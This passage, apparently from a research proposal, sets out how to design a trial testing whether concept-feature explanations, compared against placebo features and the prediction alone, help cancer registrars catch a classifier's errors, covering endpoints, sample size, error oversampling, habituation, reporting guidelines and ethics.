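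Comparing a display of the prediction and its confidence with a display of the prediction alone measures the value of a number the registry already has. The same comparison for highlighted text measures how much it helps to point the reader to a passage. Concept features are harder to verify than highlighted text and require an autoencoder, so they would have to help readers more to be worth using.

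A comparison between concept features and the prediction alone would be hard to interpret, because a list of features also takes time to read and may make the system look more authoritative. Placebo features, which describe a different report, have the same effects. If readers catch more errors with the real features than with the placebo ones, the information about the report being classified must have helped.

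The test is demanding because the placebo features come from a report with the same predicted label. If they came from a prostate report, a registrar would notice at once that "Gleason score" had nothing to do with lung tissue. Features from another "lung" report look reasonable and agree with the label as well as the real ones do. A feature that only restates the label appears in both displays, so it cannot produce a difference between them.

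The group with the prediction alone is still necessary, as these made-up results show.

| Wrong predictions caught: prediction alone | Placebo features | Real features | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 65% | The content of the features helps |
| 50% | 65% | 65% | Any list of features makes readers more careful |
| 50% | 35% | 50% | Wrong features do harm, and real ones don't help |

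Without that group, the first and last rows would both show a 15-point advantage for real features.

### Evidence from placebo explanations

The idea of a placebo explanation goes back to an experiment by Langer and colleagues, in which a researcher asked to go ahead of people at a library photocopier. When the request was small, 60 per cent agreed when given no reason, 94 per cent when the researcher claimed to be in a rush, and 93 per cent when given the empty reason "because I have to make copies".

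Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) tried something similar with a mock nutrition app in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*. Thirty people planned meals for a mother who dislikes salad, and the app recommended a salad for lunch. None of the ten people given no explanation chose it, compared with four of ten given real explanations and four of ten given empty ones, such as a request for details "because they are necessary for the algorithm". Reported trust was also similar with real and empty explanations. The groups are too small to establish the effect, but Eiband and colleagues make a good case for using placebo explanations as a baseline. *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI* (2018) found that most studies compared explanations only with no explanation.

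People may like real and empty explanations equally and still perform better with the real ones. In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025), people who received explanations they could act on scored higher on the puzzles than people who received empty ones, but the two groups did not differ significantly in satisfaction.

The closest precedent for swapping explanations between cases is *Quality Without Usefulness*, in which Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) asked two language models to judge the size of the error in an energy forecast. The models were right 45.0 per cent of the time without a written explanation, 47.9 per cent with the correct one and 45.8 per cent with one from a different forecast. Their confidence was about the same with either explanation. In another task, the models had to identify forecasts based on corrupted data, and explanations halved their success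 rate, from 30 to 15 per cent. Because the judges were not people, the study is more useful as a guide to method than as evidence about registrars.

A placebo can also reduce trust. *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019) found, in an image-classification experiment, that people underestimated a system's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them. A registrar who sees "TTF-1 positive" beside a report that lists it as negative may stop trusting the display and read everything closely. She would then catch more errors, and the placebo could outperform the real features. The time she spends and the number of correct labels she rejects would show whether this had happened.

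### Endpoints

The main endpoint is the share of wrong predictions that readers reject. A reader can reject "lung" and still enter the wrong site, so the study should measure final accuracy separately. It should also measure the share of correct predictions that readers reject and the time they spend on each report. Two specialists should determine the correct site for each report beforehand, from the text alone, with a third to resolve disagreements.

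A single combined score can hide whether explanations help people override wrong advice, which is the result that matters most to a registry. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised a combined score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. All of the gain came from right advice, which people accepted 74.6 per cent of the time with explanations and 69.9 per cent without. They overrode wrong advice 37.7 per cent of the time with explanations and 40.0 per cent without, a difference that could easily be chance.

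Final accuracy also depends on how often the classifier is wrong. If *e* is the share of wrong predictions, *k* the share of those that readers correct, and *w* the share of right predictions that they wrongly overturn, then

accuracy = (1 − e)(1 − w) + e k

In this made-up example, features help readers correct more errors but also lead them to overturn a few more right predictions.

| | Prediction alone | Concept features |
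|---|---|---|
| Wrong predictions corrected (k) | 50% | 65% |
| Right predictions wrongly overturned (w) | 1% | 2% |
| Final accuracy if 10% of predictions are wrong | 94.1% | 94.7% |
| Final accuracy if 3% of predictions are wrong | 97.5% | 97.0% |

The same display would improve accuracy in an experiment with many errors but reduce it in a registry with few. At an error rate of 3 per cent, the 15-point gain in corrections raises final accuracy only if *w* rises by less than about half a percentage point. Researchers should therefore recalculate final accuracy using the error rate of the registry that would use the display.

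The study should report trust separately and not count it as a benefit. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new display helped people find an AI agent's errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on accuracy. It would be more informative to ask readers how many labels they think were wrong and compare their estimates with the true number.

### The number of readers

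Suppose that readers with placebo features catch 50 per cent of wrong predictions (p₁) and readers with real features catch 65 per cent (p₂). To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this difference at the 5 per cent significance level, each group needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

or about 167 judgements of wrong predictions. The assumed rates are close to those in the email study in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, although that study compared concepts with the label alone.

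The formula treats every judgement as independent, but a careful registrar will tend to catch many errors and a hurried one few. If each reader judges 20 wrong predictions and the correlation between two judgements by the same reader is 0.05, the number must be multiplied by

1 + (20 − 1) × 0.05 = 1.95

This gives about 326 judgements, or 17 readers per group and 85 in all. Less favourable assumptions raise the number considerably.

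| Assumptions | Judgements of wrong predictions per group | Readers per group |
|---|---|---|
| 50% against 65%, correlation 0.05 | 326 | 17 |
| The same, with four main comparisons instead of one | 463 | 24 |
| The same as the first row, but correlation 0.10 | 485 | 25 |
| 50% against 60%, correlation 0.05 | 751 | 38 |

With 17 readers per group, the study should therefore have one main comparison, between real and placebo features. Even then, finding no difference would be inconclusive. If both groups caught half of the errors, the 95 per cent interval for the difference would run from about −11 to +11 percentage points. Narrowing it to ±5 points would take about 75 readers per group. Lukassen and colleagues addressed this problem by deciding in advance which effects were too small to matter, but most of their estimates were too imprecise to rule out larger ones.

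The wrong predictions also need to vary. The email study drew its errors from a pool of only six emails, so its result might depend on those six. A registry could draw each reader's 20 errors from a pool of several hundred, and the analysis could allow for differences between reports as well as between readers.

### Oversampled errors and vigilance

At the 97 per cent accuracy that SEER registries require, 20 errors occur in about 667 reports. Each reader would need 22 hours at two minutes per report. If researchers put 20 errors among 200 reports instead, each reader would need under seven hours, but one label in ten would be wrong and readers might notice the higher error rate.

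People miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's routine screening over nine months. The radiologists missed 30 per cent of the cancers. When six of them later read all 100 cases in a laboratory, they missed 12 per cent. False alarms were more frequent in the laboratory (27 per cent against 20), but the difference was not significant. The setting changed along with the share of cancers, so the share may not explain the whole gap. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) reports the same pattern among people who label images.

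A trial with many errors would therefore probably overstate how many errors a registrar catches in ordinary work, whichever display she uses. The effect on the difference between displays is harder to predict. Watchful readers may catch most errors without help, leaving little for the features to add, or they may study the features more closely than a registrar would after hundreds of reports.

Frequent errors don't always make clinicians vigilant, though. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among the most experienced readers and from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced readers.

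The order of the errors matters too. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people who had just seen an AI agent fail visibly resolved 12 of 24 hidden defects in the next task. When one correct task came in between, they resolved 1 of 11. The numbers are small, but they suggest that a registrar who has just caught an error will check the next report more closely. Each reader should therefore get the reports in a different random order, without feedback.

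The study could avoid oversampling by using reports on which the classifier abstains. By the earlier estimate, the classifier's top prediction for the primary site is wrong in about 35 per cent of these, so finding 20 errors would take about 57 reports, or two hours of reading. However, the result would not apply to labels that the registry accepts automatically.

For those labels, researchers could follow the main trial with a smaller one during ordinary work, inserting known errors at a low rate, as Evans and colleagues did. None of their radiologists reported recognising an inserted case. *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model* similarly used sets of reports with deliberate errors, then 800 consecutive real reports. It treats the results from the first part as a stress test.

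A longer trial could also show whether any benefit lasts. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with changes in behaviour over repeated use. They divide the effect at a given time into two parts:

total effect = effect on a first-time user + effect of habituation

If features raise error detection by 15 points at first, but detection is 10 points lower among readers who have used them for a month than among first-time users, the total effect is only 5 points. Wang and Baiocchi propose measuring these parts separately by giving some readers assistance throughout, giving others none, and having the rest start or stop using it at staggered times. Results from the readers who stop would also show whether they had become worse at checking reports unaided. This design needs more readers than the five-group trial, so it makes sense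 only for a display that has already shown a benefit.

### Reporting guidelines and objections

*Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems* (Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues, 2022) presents DECIDE-AI, a 27-item checklist developed through a consensus process with 151 experts. The checklist covers small studies in live care, where the AI affects real patients, so it would apply to a later pilot with oncologists but only loosely to a trial on archived reports. According to *Artificial Intelligence, Multi-Omics, and Multimodal Integration in Precision Radiotherapy*, SPIRIT-AI covers the protocol of a randomised trial, and CONSORT-AI covers the published results, including an analysis of errors.

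DECIDE-AI makes comparison groups optional, because early studies often have other aims and are usually too small to measure effectiveness. It also has no items on interpretability or trust. Vasey and colleagues explain that there was no accepted way to measure either, and that some experts doubted whether a system's clinical value depends on interpretability. Counting the errors clinicians catch avoids the measurement problem, because it doesn't require agreement on what makes an explanation interpretable.

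Some experts would question the need for such a trial. Innani and colleagues cite a panel of 37 experts convened by the European Society for Medical Oncology, which recommended explainability for AI-based biomarkers but did not require it. They also cite Ghassemi and colleagues, who argue that current explanations offer "false hope" for decisions about individual patients. If they are right, a registry should spend its money on validating the classifier. The trial could support that conclusion by showing that readers do just as well with the prediction alone.

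Placebo features also raise an ethical concern because they mislead professionals about the system they are using. Using archived reports would remove the risk to patients and to the registry's data. On the consent form, the researchers could warn every reader that some displays may contain irrelevant information, without saying which. The warning might make readers more suspicious than registrars normally are, but it would affect all the groups equally at the outset.

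A trial for registries needs people who read pathology reports for a living, even if recruiting 85 of them means involving several registries. Members of the public would be cheaper to recruit, but they may respond differently. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) describes experiments by Xu and colleagues on skin diagnosis, in which explanations made lay people more likely to follow the AI uncritically, while experienced physicians were better at resisting wrong advice.

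A disappointing result could still come from a poorly designed display, as Wang and Baiocchi point out for algorithmic assistance in general. Stage one would make inaccurate feature names a less likely cause, and a small pilot could show whether readers understand the display. The classifier would have to stay fixed during the trial. If the registry retrained it afterwards, the features could change, and researchers would have to repeat at least stage one before relying on the result.
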